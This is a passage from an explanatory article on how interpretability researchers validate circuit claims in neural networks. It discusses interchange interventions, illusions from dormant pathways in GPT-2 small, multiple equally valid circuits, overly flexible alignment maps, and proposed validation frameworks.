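The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries the number to the output. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has exactly the predicted effect, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged.

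Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP is between the name movers and the heads that send the position signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 hidden units write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP and on the residual stream, then repeated each swap using only the part of the direction that later components read. For the residual stream, they took this to be the part the name movers read.

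| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP appears to control the position signal, but most of its effect disappears when the part that the output weights map to zero is removed. Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer.

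A dormant pathway could also make the failing subnetwork in the two-template example pass the test. Suppose that "Mary" is always the answer in the first template and "John" in the second, and that the subnetwork's activations are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The first coordinate, the template direction, varies but doesn't affect the choice of name. The second, the answer direction, is dormant. Swapping along the direction halfway between them changes (10, 0) to (0, −10), and the later layers output "John" as predicted. DAS could therefore find a direction that gives 100% accuracy on pairs with different answers, even though the subnetwork has no answer information of its own. Balancing the templates prevents this, and checking the subnetwork's output without any swap reveals it.

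In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the MLP direction changed the preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, in a model that answers 91.6% correctly. They see this as a failed search rather than an illusion, and report accuracies around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components usually share a signal, so a component that moves the output halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

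Wu and colleagues also argue that the check in the table rejects good directions. In the copying network, they take the third unit, which carries the number, and keep only the part of its direction that affects the output. Their swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and theirs is shorter. When rescaled to length 1, it gives 5. The corresponding part of the misleading direction would also give 5, because only one direction in that hidden layer affects the output. The example is too simple to show whether the check works in a real MLP.

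The two groups also disagree about what counts as an illusion. One could argue that the swap separates two real signals in the MLP that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the copying network, a rotation of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. But in GPT-2 they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the directions are hard to attribute to anything the MLP learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier component's contribution at that position passes through it.

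### Several explanations with perfect scores

Perfect interchange accuracy can also be consistent with more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", with different intermediate steps.

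The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 subnetworks that made no errors, and the neurons in each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They then searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms could be running. They found 159 places with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such place, and the median number of places rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

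XOR has only four possible inputs, so only 16 pairs of base and source inputs could rule out an explanation. A language task provides far more pairs. Training on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations. But larger networks have more places where an algorithm could be implemented, and the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

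Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough for predicting or controlling a network without being the only one. If a subnetwork passes an interchange test, a researcher can call it one faithful account of the behavior, but needs further evidence to call it the circuit.

### When the alignment map does the work

Interchange accuracy can be perfect even when the network doesn't perform the behavior. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. An intervention combines one block of coordinates from the source with the rest from the base. Many of these combinations never occur in an ordinary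 run, so φ can match them to whatever activations produce the output the algorithm predicts.

Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps even for networks that don't solve the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task reached 100% in untrained Pythia models. High interchange accuracy, like high CKA, can therefore occur in a network that doesn't implement the behavior.

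One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the accuracy of the most flexible map was near 100% throughout. Restricting the maps in this way assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds this assumption plausible because later parts of a system can probably use linearly decodable information easily. It also notes that researchers in neuroscience and deep learning have questioned the assumption. As of August 2025, its authors knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store variables this way.

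Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, a sign that the map had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can connect unrelated features to imitate a hypothesized variable. In one task, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed more expressive maps, but more flexible linear maps made spurious pathways more likely. A circuit researcher can often avoid the problem by swapping the complete outputs of the named heads, which requires no learned map.

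Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorized their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low. But such tests don't rule out a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and its effect persisted.

Another safeguard is to run the test where it should fail. *How to Choose an Instrument*, a checklist from the Mechanistic Validity framework, calls for measuring interchange accuracy on an unrelated variable, with random directions, and in an untrained model. The untrained-model test would have exposed the nonlinear maps. The checklist also suggests that accuracy on the target be at least twice that on the unrelated variable. Guessing gives 50% on a variable with two equally common values, so only a perfect score on the target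 could meet this standard. Subtracting the chance level from both scores first would make the ratio more useful.

### What a circuit claim should report

*How to Choose an Instrument* calls for a first publication to include evidence of necessity and sufficiency, along with baselines from random directions and an untrained model. Its list of tests doesn't include CKA, although the same framework's entry on CKA recommends it for comparing a circuit with its model.

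Bayat Makou and colleagues treat CKA as correlational evidence, to be read alongside ablation, transfer between conditions and interchange interventions, and they write that no single test would be decisive. To check whether their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized answer, with the first token of each prompt selecting the rule. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on one another's prompts, while the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control tested only the overlap and transfer of circuits, so it doesn't show whether CKA would have distinguished the two rules.

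Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a predict-intervene-validate pipeline that puts more weight on predictions fixed in advance. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data and checks it on new models. The researcher then intervenes with controls and at several strengths, and finally tests the claim in a new setting without retuning anything. Bugaud applied this pipeline to a mechanism in simple recurrent networks. The predictions had 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall on 300 new models, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds.

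The pipeline offers a fair way to test similarity scores, though it gives them no special role. A researcher could register the prediction that subnetworks with a CKA above 0.9 will perform the behavior, then measure how often the prediction holds for subnetworks nobody has examined yet. The framework suits claims about many models better than a claim about one circuit in GPT-2 small, where the new cases would have to be new prompts or subnetworks.

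In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues define validity by axioms. A valid interpretation lets a researcher switch between the network and the algorithm partway through a computation without changing the result. For the Mary and John task, one could run GPT-2 through layer 8, translate its activation into "the second name is repeated", and let the algorithm finish. One could also start with the algorithm, translate its variable into an activation, and let the later layers finish. Palumbo and colleagues applied the approach to a model that solves logic problems and to one that does modular addition. The definition doesn't require activations to be similar. An activation typical of neither run would be acceptable if the later layers produced the right output from it. But the translations must be limited, because a flexible enough one could do the computation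 itself, as the nonlinear maps did.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use representational similarity to test whether two models implement the same algorithm when nobody has written that algorithm down. For each model, they make variants by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into another, and test whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. Their score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if this happens only half the time, as expected if the algorithms are the same.

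The first test used 600 small transformers, all at least 96% accurate, built to detect permutations by six known methods. The score was high for models that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the four methods based on sorting, but 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. On the Mary and John task, where earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, the average was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

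These results show that similarity can distinguish mechanisms that accuracy cannot. But Sun and Toneva compare each score with a baseline, the variation among networks that should share a mechanism, rather than with a fixed cutoff. Their method also needs a circuit to start from, because it makes the variants by changing everything outside that circuit. If the circuit is wrong, some variants may no longer implement the original algorithm, so researchers have to validate the circuit by intervention before they can rely on the similarity score.
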